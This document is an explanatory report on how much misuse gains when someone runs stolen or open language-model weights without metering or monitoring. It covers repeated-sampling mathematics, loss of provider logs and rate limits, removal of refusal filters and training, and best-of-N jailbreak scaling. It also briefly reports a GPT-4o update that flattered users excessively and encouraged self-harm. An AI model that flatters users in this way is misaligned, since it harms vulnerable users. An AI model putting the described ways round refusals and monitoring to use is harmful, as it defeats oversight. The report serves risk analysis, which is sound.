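# Unlimited sampling from stolen model weights: what misuse gains when no one meters or monitors use

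## What changes when a user holds the weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers. Most of the companies that build the strongest models keep that file on their own machines and sell access to the model over the internet. They charge for use, keep records and can turn customers away. Someone who has the file can run the model without the company, repeating the same task as many times as their hardware allows, and can do so without anyone else knowing. The worry is that unlimited, unmonitored use helps people misuse the model, for instance to search other people's software for flaws.

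Model weights reach outsiders in two ways. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish them for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Other weights are leaked or stolen. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how AI companies could protect their models from theft, knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently. Most research on the subject concerns published models because researchers can get them. The findings largely apply to stolen models too, since a copy runs the same way whoever has it. But a thief may keep the copy secret, and the developer may never have released the stolen model at all.

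### Weights, tokens and chance

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, according to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights after its mistakes. Running the finished model is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says the resources for developing a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND's analysis, the thief then needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, to use the model "without restrictions or monitoring."

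The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three words make about four tokens on average. It produces one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures make less likely tokens come up more often. The software adds each new token to the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so two runs that differ in one early token can end up very different.

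The same request can therefore produce different answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent outputs from identical inputs among the weaknesses of current systems. This is a problem for anyone who needs the right answer the first time, but less of a problem for a user who can discard wrong answers.

### A program and twenty tests

Suppose a user wants a short program that counts the days between two dates, and has twenty tests for it, each a pair of dates with the correct count. At one point the program must either add one to the total or leave it alone. One complete try at the task is called an attempt, or sample. Suppose the model wrongly adds one in 70% of attempts and makes no other mistakes. Its single-attempt success rate is then 30%.

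The simplest way to improve on that is to ask fifty times and run the tests on all fifty programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied this procedure, which it calls repeated sampling. The user draws many independent answers from a model at a temperature above zero, then uses a verifier to pick one. A verifier is anything that tells the user whether an attempt succeeded, such as the twenty tests. An attempt can be much longer than one answer. In the paper's work on real software faults, each attempt was a whole back-and-forth between the model and a set of editing tools.

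Brown and colleagues split the method's success into two parts. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the expected share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Precision is how often the user can identify the right answer among those attempts. Brown and colleagues also point out that if a model gives every possible text some probability above zero, unlimited sampling will eventually produce a solution to every task. This has no practical use, so the important measure is how far coverage rises within a number of attempts that somebody could actually run.

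The other methods are variations on this one. If none of the fifty programs passes all twenty tests, for example, the user can keep one that passes nineteen. This is best-of-N selection, which means making N attempts and keeping the one the verifier rates highest. Where no tests exist, a second model can score the attempts, but the result can then be no better than that model's judgement.

A user can also run the tests before the program is finished, an approach called verifier-guided search. Suppose eight of the tests cover dates within a single year. The user has the model write only the part of the program that handles those dates, discards the drafts that fail, and has the model build on the rest, perhaps showing it the error messages. Brown and colleagues did not test this approach, but they named feedback from test runs and access to earlier attempts as likely improvements on their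 own method, though each attempt would take more compute.

More hardware speeds up some of these methods more than others. A user with fifty times the machines can run fifty independent attempts in parallel and finish in the time of one. Search with error messages is partly serial, because the second draft cannot begin until the first has failed. So is a single long attempt with a larger token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may read and write before it has to stop. More machines allow more of these serial attempts but do little to shorten any one of them.

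Repeated attempts work unusually well in this example for two reasons. First, the tests take little effort to run and are nearly always right, though a wrong program can still pass. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year gives correct counts for any dates between March 1900 and February 2100, so it passes all twenty tests if they fall in that span. It is a false positive because it is still wrong about 1900. Second, a failed attempt changes nothing, so the fifty-first starts from the same place as the first. We can call the tests a resettable target. A letter of application is a one-shot target, because an employer who has read a bad letter will remember it when reading the applicant's next one.

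### Metered access and unmetered inference

A paying customer and someone who holds the weights can both use all of these methods, but under different terms. Metered access is use through a provider's service, which charges for, limits and logs that use and can end it. Unmetered inference is running the model on hardware that the user controls. That hardware may be rented from a cloud company, and the NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are the most likely to run in commercial data centres. In that case, the cloud company has the customer's name and bills them.

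The most obvious difference is volume. Providers of hosted models usually charge by the token and can cap the rate of requests. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that models on a user's own or rented machines have no such limits, and that users can generate tokens as they need them, "depending on infrastructure". Removing the quota therefore adds attempts only if the user has the hardware to run them, and a provider's data centres may be hundreds of times larger than anything a thief can assemble. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on thieves' motives that he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. A customer with a large budget might therefore get more attempts in a day from the hosted service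 than a thief gets from a small set of machines.

A weight holder can run the model more efficiently than a chatbot service, which has to answer each customer quickly. As Brown and colleagues explain, that requirement can force the provider to process fewer requests at once on each chip and leave some of its capacity idle. Someone who wants ten thousand answers to a single prompt doesn't need any particular one quickly, so they can use the chips at full capacity and share the work of reading the prompt across all ten thousand. Bulk sampling this way costs less than sending the same number of parallel requests to a service built for chat. The advantage comes from bulk processing, though, which a provider could also sell.

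A provider can log what customers ask and look for patterns in the logs. Once outsiders have the weights, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer has no central point from which to observe use. Developers can still study abuse of comparable hosted services or inspect modified versions that people post in public, but neither would reveal a private stolen copy. Losing these logs matters particularly when a user relies on repeated attempts, because each attempt on a hosted service gives a monitor more evidence. Ten thousand near-identical requests from one account for help with a piece of code are much more conspicuous than a single request.

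A provider can also withdraw a hosted model or block a user. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists rate limits, detection of unusual activity, investigation of abuse and updates to safeguards among the other powers that a developer loses over every downloaded copy. Defenders do have one small advantage, because a stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft while the provider's customers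 move on to better models.

The last contrast concerns refusals. Hosted models decline some requests for two separate reasons. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and they surround it with filters that check what goes in and what comes out. The filters are separate software, and a thief who takes only the weights leaves them behind; where a developer does supply filters with a published model, Casper and colleagues call them trivial for users to disable. Refusal training is in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can alter that behaviour as well. (The thief also leaves behind the useful parts of the product, such as web access and the software that lets a model use tools, and has to replace them.)

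### Asking again and trying again

Because models can refuse requests, "more attempts" can mean two things. A user may try to get past a safeguard by repeating a refused request until the model complies. A user who gets an answer every time may instead be trying to get past the limits of the model's ability, repeating the request until an answer works, as with the program and its twenty tests.

Asking again does work on hosted models to some degree. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure appears next to a finding on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, so it may not measure refusals alone. It does show that a safeguard's record against one attempt is a poor predictor of its record against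 ten.

Someone who holds the weights can change whether the model refuses, so they mostly don't need to repeat requests to get past refusals. Suppose a hosted model refuses nine in ten requests of a certain kind and gets one in five right among those it answers. One request in fifty then gives the user something that works. Without refusals, the rate is one in five. This tenfold gain doesn't depend on unlimited sampling, because it applies from the first attempt. Figures for repeated attempts against a safeguard are therefore little help in estimating what unlimited sampling is worth to a thief. The relevant evidence comes from tasks where the model did not refuse and the task itself was hard.

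### What the comparison has to hold fixed

The NTIA assessed the release of model weights by what it called marginal risk, the additional risk from widely available weights compared with closed models or other technology. A danger that is equally great with and without open weights does not count. The same approach works for the narrower question of what a user gains when no one meters or monitors sampling. The comparison is between two users with the same skill, budget, task and model, one working through the provider's service and the other on their own hardware. The task should be one that the service would also attempt, so that refusals don't affect the result.

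A real theft will seldom change only how freely someone can use a model. Banerjee considers access to a frontier model before its public release as one motive for theft, and he thinks this has decent value if the model can speed up the thief's own AI research. That thief gains a better model as well as freer use, so if they find software flaws that nobody else could, the better model may be the whole explanation. Differences in skill also make the effect of freer use harder to isolate. Solaiman and colleagues point out that running an open-weight model without a ready-made interface takes technical knowledge, so the people who manage it will tend to be more capable than the average chatbot customer. The fairest comparisons would use a model that its developer offers both as a download and as a paid service, such as DeepSeek v3.

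On many tasks, the extra attempts that stolen weights allow would make no difference. Suppose a customer of the service can make 100 attempts and the weight holder 10,000. Both will almost certainly finish a task at which the model succeeds once in five tries, and probably neither will finish one at which it succeeds once in a million. The weight holder has an advantage only on the tasks in between, where success is too rare for 100 attempts but common enough for 10,000.

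## The mathematics of repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The day-counting program in the last section had p = 0.3, and ten attempts bring the chance of a correct program to 97%.

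Setting the expression equal to 0.95 and solving for k shows that a 95% chance of success takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 299 attempts at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. When p is small, the number is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a 95% chance requires about three times the average.

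*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p of succeeding, lies between 1 − e^(−kp) and kp. While kp is well below 1, the chance is close to kp, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. Once kp reaches 3, the chance is about 95% and further attempts add little.

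On a one-in-a-million task, a weight holder who can make 10,000 attempts still has at most a 1% chance of success. The gap between the weight holder and a customer who can make 100 attempts is widest when p is about one in 2,150, where the customer has a 4.5% chance and the weight holder 99%. The gap exceeds 50 percentage points when p is between roughly one in 14,000 and one in 145. That range spans a factor of about 100, the same as the ratio between the two budgets.

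### Correlated attempts and impossible tasks

Answers that the software draws from one model, with one prompt and fixed settings, are independent, because each starts from the same place with new random draws. But a flaw in the shared model, prompt or settings affects every attempt. Suppose half of the prompts a user might write for some task leave out a detail that the model needs. With those prompts p is zero, and with the others it is 2%. The average across all the prompts is 1% per attempt, and the formula gives a 95% chance of success within 299 attempts. But a user who writes one prompt and runs it 299 times succeeds only about half the time, because a prompt with the detail almost always works within 299 attempts and one without it never works, however many times the user runs it. Writing a new prompt for every attempt would bring the chance back to 95%.

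A missing library on the test machine would have the same effect on a long run with tools. Dependence between attempts can also help the user. A model that reads the error messages from its earlier drafts may do better each time, in which case the formula understates the chance of success. With a one-shot target, p usually falls after a failure, and the attempts may end early because somebody notices them.

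If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of small research models, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and no Pythia model solved any of them. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. After 10,000 failures, p is probably below three in 10,000, because by the 3/p rule a p of at least that size would have produced a success with at least 95% probability. The failures don't prove that p is zero, but in practice a p of one in a trillion is no different from zero.

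Sampling settings can make p exactly zero. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. If every correct program needs a token outside that set at some point, p is zero with that setting and above zero without it. The best temperature also depended on the number of attempts. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps when only one in a hundred has to be right. So p depends on the prompt and the settings as well as on the model and the task.

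### Estimating coverage from a limited number of attempts

Nobody can observe p directly. A researcher could measure coverage at k attempts by making exactly k attempts at each task and counting the tasks solved, but luck would affect the result a lot. The researcher could instead make n attempts at each task and use the share that succeeded as p in the formula. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. It is too low on average, because underestimating p raises the estimated chance that all k attempts fail by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it.

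Their estimator avoids the bias. For each task, make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that succeed. Then compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, include no correct one. The average over all tasks is pass@k. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per task to estimate coverage for k up to 100.

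One example task had p = 0.005, so the true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%. If many researchers each made 200 attempts and put their observed success rates into the simple formula, their answers would average about 33%, compared with 39% if they used the estimator. Individual estimates could still be far off, since more than a third of the researchers would see no successes and report zero.

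The n attempts have to be independent draws for the same task, so twenty tests on one program count as one attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of tests run on a single program as n.

The estimator also can't go beyond k = n. With data from 200 attempts per task, estimating the success rate at 10,000 requires an assumption about the tasks that none of the 200 attempts solved.

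### Why the average improves so slowly

Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 programming problems in Chen and colleagues' test with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, had been 0.288 for every problem, the chance of failing a given problem a hundred times in a row would have been about two in a quadrillion, and Codex would almost certainly have solved them all. But 28.8% is an average, and p varied widely between problems. For three that the paper prints, p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success on these takes 2, 17 and 598 attempts respectively.

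Brown and colleagues found that coverage over a mixed set of tasks often follows a power law. There are two common ways to write it. One uses the logarithm of coverage:

−ln(coverage) ≈ a k^(−b)

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted to a particular model and set of tasks. (Brown and colleagues write ln(coverage) ≈ a k^b and let both numbers be negative, which comes to the same thing.) The other uses the unsolved share:

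1 − coverage ≈ a k^(−b)

The two versions are nearly equivalent when coverage is high, because −ln(1 − u) is close to u when u, the fraction of tasks unsolved, is small. The logarithmic version gives 0.051 when 5% of tasks are unsolved, but 0.69 when half are, so the two are not interchangeable at low coverage.

This law is puzzling at first because the failure rate on any single task, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data on Pythia models and 128 mathematics problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law.

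Their explanation depends on the tasks with p near zero. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved every task with p well above 1/k, so nearly all the unsolved tasks have p of about 1/k or less. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If there are enough very hard tasks for that share to shrink only as a power of 1/k, the unsolved share shrinks as the same power.

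In a collection where the share of tasks with p below any value x is x^0.3, about half the tasks have p above 0.1, a quarter have p between 0.01 and 0.1, and an eighth have p between 0.001 and 0.01. Each further tenfold range holds about half as many tasks as the one above it. The average p is 0.23. The table compares this collection with a single task whose p equals that average.

| Attempts | Chance that a task with p = 0.23 is still unsolved | Share of the mixed collection still unsolved |
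|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 7% | 44.1% |
| 100 | under 1 in 100 billion | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 5.7% |

After the first few attempts, each tenfold increase halves what is left of the mixed collection.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems about this, one in each direction. Both concern the density f(p), which describes how thickly the tasks are packed around each value of p. The first theorem gives a sufficient condition. If f(p) behaves like A p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, with A and b positive and any correction a higher power of p, then for large k

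−ln(coverage) ≈ A Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The second theorem is the converse. If −ln(coverage) behaves like a k^(−b) for large k then, under mild regularity conditions, f(p) must behave like (a/Γ(b)) p^(b−1) near zero. A true power law in k therefore requires this pile-up of hard tasks.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the core of the proof for a user with a perfect verifier. The unsolved share is the average of (1 − p)^k over all tasks, or the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) from 0 to 1. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is within a few multiples of 1/k. Only the behaviour of f near zero matters, so A p^(b−1) can replace f(p). Substituting u = kp takes a factor of k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves the integral of u^(b−1) e^(−u), which defines Γ(b).

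The Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, is a convenient case because the answer is exact. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). The unsolved share after k attempts is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

For large k this approaches [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] k^(−α). The exponent b is therefore α, which controls how many tasks have p near zero, while β affects only the constant factor. The collection in the table is a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 1. With α = β = 1, every value of p is equally common and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). In the real data, the largest p in most of the distributions was well below 1, perhaps 0.01 or 0.1, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to rescale the curves to fit them.

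Researchers can also use a fitted curve to estimate coverage beyond k = n. Tasks with no successes in n attempts probably have p of about 1/n or less, so the estimate depends on the curve putting the right number of tasks in that range. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, had about a tenth of the relative error of an ordinary fit to the coverage curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends such fits to predict coverage at high k, but notes that statisticians know of no best unbiased estimator for the rescaling. Any such prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve where researchers have seen only failures.

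### When there is no power law

If every task has the same p, the average failure rate falls exponentially with k, just as it does for each task. If p varies, the average still falls exponentially eventually, provided the hardest task has p clearly above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues analyze a collection with the same number of tasks in each tenfold range of p, down to some minimum. Coverage improves slowly until k is large enough to solve the hardest tasks, and then the unsolved share drops sharply. If a tenth of the tasks have p of zero, coverage never rises above 90%.

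*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the result as two cases. Either the density of tasks near p = 0 follows a power of p and the unsolved share follows a power law in k, or tasks with p near zero are so rare that the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k. But Brown and colleagues point out that their law fits some of their own data poorly, especially the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on formal mathematical proofs.

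Nobody has shown why so many collections of tasks should have the concentration of p near zero that the power law requires. *DecompRL* (2026) offers one interpretation. If we measure a task's difficulty by the logarithm of 1/p, the power law implies that difficulties follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. This could mean that a task has several separate sources of difficulty and the worst one determines how hard it is overall. Schaeffer and colleagues give two more mundane reasons. People who build benchmarks deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to notice and report a neat power law than an untidy curve.

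The exponent b depends on both the model and the collection of tasks, which matters for estimating misuse. A benchmark's designers choose its tasks, but someone with stolen weights has a different collection, and the theorems don't determine the exponent for it.

### Diminishing returns

Where the power law holds, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is four times as many at b = 0.5 and about ten times as many at b = 0.3. Cutting the unsolved share from 10% to 1% at b = 0.3 takes more than two thousand times as many attempts.

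In Schaeffer and colleagues' fits to the mathematics problems, b rose with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia to 0.37 for the largest. Halving takes about 36 times as many attempts at the lower value and 6.5 times as many at the higher. The Pythia models date from 2023 and were weak even then, so these figures show how much b can vary but do not predict its value for a current model.

Going from the customer's 100 attempts per task to the weight holder's 10,000 divides the share of unsolved tasks by 100^b. That factor is 10 at b = 0.5, 4 at b = 0.3 and only 2.4 at b = 0.19. In the collection from the table, the customer leaves 22.5% of the tasks unsolved and the weight holder leaves 5.7%, so the weight holder solves about 17 more tasks in every hundred.

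The weight holder makes less than a hundred times as many attempts as the customer, because a user with a reliable verifier stops once an attempt succeeds. In that collection, the customer averages about 32 attempts per task and the weight holder about 810, or 25 times as many. About 70% of the weight holder's attempts go to tasks that remain unsolved.

### One target or many

Whether the steep single-task curve or the shallow average applies to a user depends on what they want and what they know. The single-task curve applies to someone who has one particular target and has measured p on an identical copy of it. If p is 0.01, 299 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If they all fail, the next 299 have the same chance, provided the measurement was right.

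For someone who wants to succeed with as many targets on a long list as possible, the average success rate across targets matters, and the power law describes how much of the list is left. A user who needs only one success, on any target, can largely ignore the power law because they can skip the hard tasks that slow the average down. A long list also partly replaces repetition. One attempt at each of a hundred tasks with p = 0.001 gives the same 9.5% chance of at least one success as a hundred attempts at one of them.

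Often a user has a single target and doesn't know its p. If all they know is that the target resembles those in some collection, the collection's average success rate is also their own chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that p is very small. Under a power law, a user who has failed k times has a chance of 1 − 2^(−b) of succeeding at least once in another k attempts. That is 19% at b = 0.3 and 29% at b = 0.5, and it is about the same whether k is a hundred or ten thousand. If those attempts also fail, each further round needs twice as many attempts as the last to give the same chance. This probably describes someone searching unfamiliar software for a flaw better than the single-task formula does, and such a user also has to allow for the possibility that the flaw isn't there.

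### Checks along the way

A long task can have a very low probability of success, p, even when each step is fairly easy. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and the steps are independent. A full run succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024. If the user can check only the final result, the first success takes 1,024 full runs on average, which is 10,240 steps.

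If the user can check every step and, after a failure, restore the state from just before it, each step takes two attempts on average. The ten-step task therefore takes an average of 20 step attempts, and 28 are enough for a 95% chance of finishing. With the checks, a failure means repeating only one step. Without them, the user has to get all ten steps right in a single run, and the chance of that is the product of ten probabilities.

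Most of this gain comes from restoring the state. A user who notices each failure at once but must then start over needs the model to get ten steps right in a row, which takes 2,046 step attempts on average. Checking alone cuts the work to a fifth, and restoring the state cuts it by a further factor of about a hundred. A user can't restore a target that allows only one attempt, but can practise on a faithful copy if they have one.

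A better model helps almost as much as checks do. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, about one full run in nine succeeds even without intermediate checks.

By these numbers, unlimited sampling looks less important for tasks that a user can divide up and check, since a metered customer can easily afford 20 short attempts. It matters more when the user can check only the end result and failed runs are easy to repeat. Real tasks fall in between, because some steps have no test and an early mistake may pass its own check and cause a failure several steps later.

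### Repeating refused requests

Studies of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user repeatedly attempts requests that a model at first refused, found a similar power law across collections of requests. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed one such data set, with 159 requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each. For most of the models, the exponent was between 0.26 and 0.49. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose unsolved share fell faster than any power law. Every request to it succeeded at least once within the 10,000 attempts, so there was no cluster of requests with near-zero success rates to slow the average decline. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that treating the attempts as independent was "not fully correct" for this data set, because the experiment drew them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, but they expect this to have only a small effect on their results.

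Researchers disagree about whether the power law holds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution across requests, so the share of requests still unsolved follows a power law when the number of attempts is large. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) argues that the power law gives way to exponential improvement after enough attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects both accounts.

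Biroli studied small open-weight models and measured the exponent separately at each number of attempts. It rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand attempts, without levelling off. A single fitted exponent would therefore be badly misleading, since halving the unsolved share would take about a thousand times as many attempts at an exponent of 0.1, but only 1.4 times as many at 2. He proposes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. Under that assumption, very hard requests are rarer than any power law allows but more common than in the fast regime of *Don't Let Gains FADE*, so his proposal lies between that paper's two cases.

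He attributes the exponential improvement to the size of the test set. With 400 requests, the average is a sum of 400 exponentials, and eventually only the hardest request still contributes, so the curve becomes the curve for that request. When he repeated the analysis on random subsets, larger subsets departed from his law later, as this explanation predicts. We should also expect this from Schaeffer and colleagues' theorems, which assume a continuous spread of p. A finite list of tasks has no such spread, so it cannot follow a power law forever.

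Biroli also fitted the rival curves to the first hundred attempts and used them to predict the unsolved share at up to 10,000 attempts for two models. His own curve's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and those from Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution by factors of 1.7 and 2. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent in his data, but the data come from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mainly from one list of requests. He didn't test whether b drifts in the same way when the obstacle is the model's ability. If it does, the returns to very large numbers of attempts diminish more slowly than a fit to the first hundred would suggest.

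All these results depend on what counts as a success. Biroli used automated judges, and when he had people check a sample, only 14% of the answers his main judge had flagged for one model were actually harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the judge can matter. They drew 100 answers to each of 50 requests from Llama 2-7B, an old and small model. The success rate was 100% under a judge that counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. It was 50% under a stricter judge, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was and gave refusals zero.

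Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and these can pass a test that looks only for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong, and the stricter judge did not check whether an answer would work. They also warn that choosing from many answers can amplify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and the model never answers a request properly, the chance of at least one acceptance in 100 attempts is 63%. If the judge wrongly accepts 5%, the chance is over 99%.

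The same arithmetic applies to any verifier. Let p be the chance that a single attempt is right and f the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and suppose it always accepts a right one. A user who stops at the first accepted answer has a right one with probability p / (p + (1 − p) f). This doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts make the user more likely to get an accepted answer, but don't make that answer more likely to be right. With f at 1%, an accepted answer is right 96% of the time when p is one in five, but only 9% of the time when p is one in a thousand. A weight holder gains most from extra attempts on tasks where success is rare, and those tasks also need the most reliable verifier.

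## Experiments in coding and mathematics

In 2024, researchers usually tested a language model by giving it one attempt at each problem. Brown and colleagues measured how many problems models could solve with up to 10,000 attempts. The models they used are weak by current standards, but most later work on repeated attempts builds on their results.

The researchers used five sets of tasks. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics word problems, and MATH contains somewhat harder ones. MiniF2F-MATH restates problems from MATH in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems with test cases. SWE-bench Lite contains real bugs reported in public software projects, and a model has to edit the code until the project's own tests pass. On the first four sets, two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each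 problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange with editing tools, the researchers limited the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to 250 attempts per bug to save money.

DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, a combination of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% with one attempt. On the other four sets, the Llama models also scored below GPT-4o with one attempt but beat its single-attempt score with enough attempts.

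Some of the steepest rises came from the smallest models. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase that still left 93% unsolved. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The MATH result needs some caution, because an attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched the official one, and a weak model that writes 10,000 short answers will get some right by luck. A lucky guess is much less likely to pass as a proof in Lean or a working program.

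### Five cheap attempts against one expensive one

Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using the same editing tools for every model.

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts by the weakest model fixed more faults than one attempt by either of the stronger models, at less than a third of the cost. The comparison is a little unfair to the stronger models, which would also have fixed more with five attempts, but at five times the cost.

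These prices were for metered services. At $0.0072 per attempt, all 75,000 attempts behind the 56% result would have cost about $540. An ordinary paying customer could therefore have afforded the best-known demonstration of repeated sampling and gotten the same benefit without having the weights.

With the total amount of computation fixed, the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters) always had higher coverage than the larger one (70 billion) on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. The smaller model could make more attempts with the same computation, but presumably its chance of success on many CodeContests problems was too low for the extra attempts to make up the difference.

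Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that models in the same family had curves of similar shape, with stronger models reaching the same coverage in fewer attempts. If a small model needs ten times as many attempts to get from 20% to 40% coverage, a larger model in the same family also needs roughly ten times as many, but starts from a lower number. A better model therefore reduces the number of attempts needed by a roughly constant factor. This is one reason a thief might prefer a stolen frontier model to unlimited use of a weaker model that anyone can download.

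### Producing a right answer and recognising it

All the coverage figures assume that somebody can pick out the correct attempt. Software does this for Lean proofs and tested programs. GSM8K and MATH have no such software, so Brown and colleagues scored coverage with the official answers, which a user with a new problem would not have. They then tried three ways of choosing an answer without the official ones: majority voting, which picks the most common final answer; best-of-N selection, which picks the attempt rated highest by a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers); and majority voting weighted by the reward model's scores.

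On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, but the best of the three methods for choosing an answer improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. After 10,000 attempts, the model had produced a right answer to 126 of the 128 problems, and a user relying on that method would have chosen it for 53 of them.

Voting stops improving because extra attempts only make it more likely to select the model's most common answer, which doesn't help when that answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of attempts at a problem give the right answer and 20% give the same wrong one. A vote over a hundred attempts will probably select the wrong answer, and a vote over ten thousand almost certainly will. A reward model could in principle identify a rare right answer, but each extra attempt may also produce a wrong answer that it scores highly.

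The model usually reached its correct answers by sound reasoning, which a better verifier could have recognised, at least on school mathematics. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 GSM8K answers that had been marked correct and found it sound in over 90% of cases. Of the 15 answers to problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 had sound reasoning, and three of the other four were to a problem whose official answer was wrong.

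Software tests also have faults. In 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when the researchers ran them repeatedly on the same code. A user who makes 250 attempts has 250 chances for a wrong solution to pass by luck, although the results were similar when Brown and colleagues left those problems out. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that came with correct Python solutions had tests that rejected some of those solutions, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. Accepting a wrong answer is worse for a user than rejecting a right one, because the user stops looking instead of making more attempts.

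### The ceiling that false positives impose

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often that happens. They used two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval (the 164 problems that OpenAI published with Codex) and MBPP, for which other researchers had written extended versions with many more test cases. They let each model sample until a program passed the original tests, as a user would, and then ran the extended tests to check whether the program was correct. They had at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

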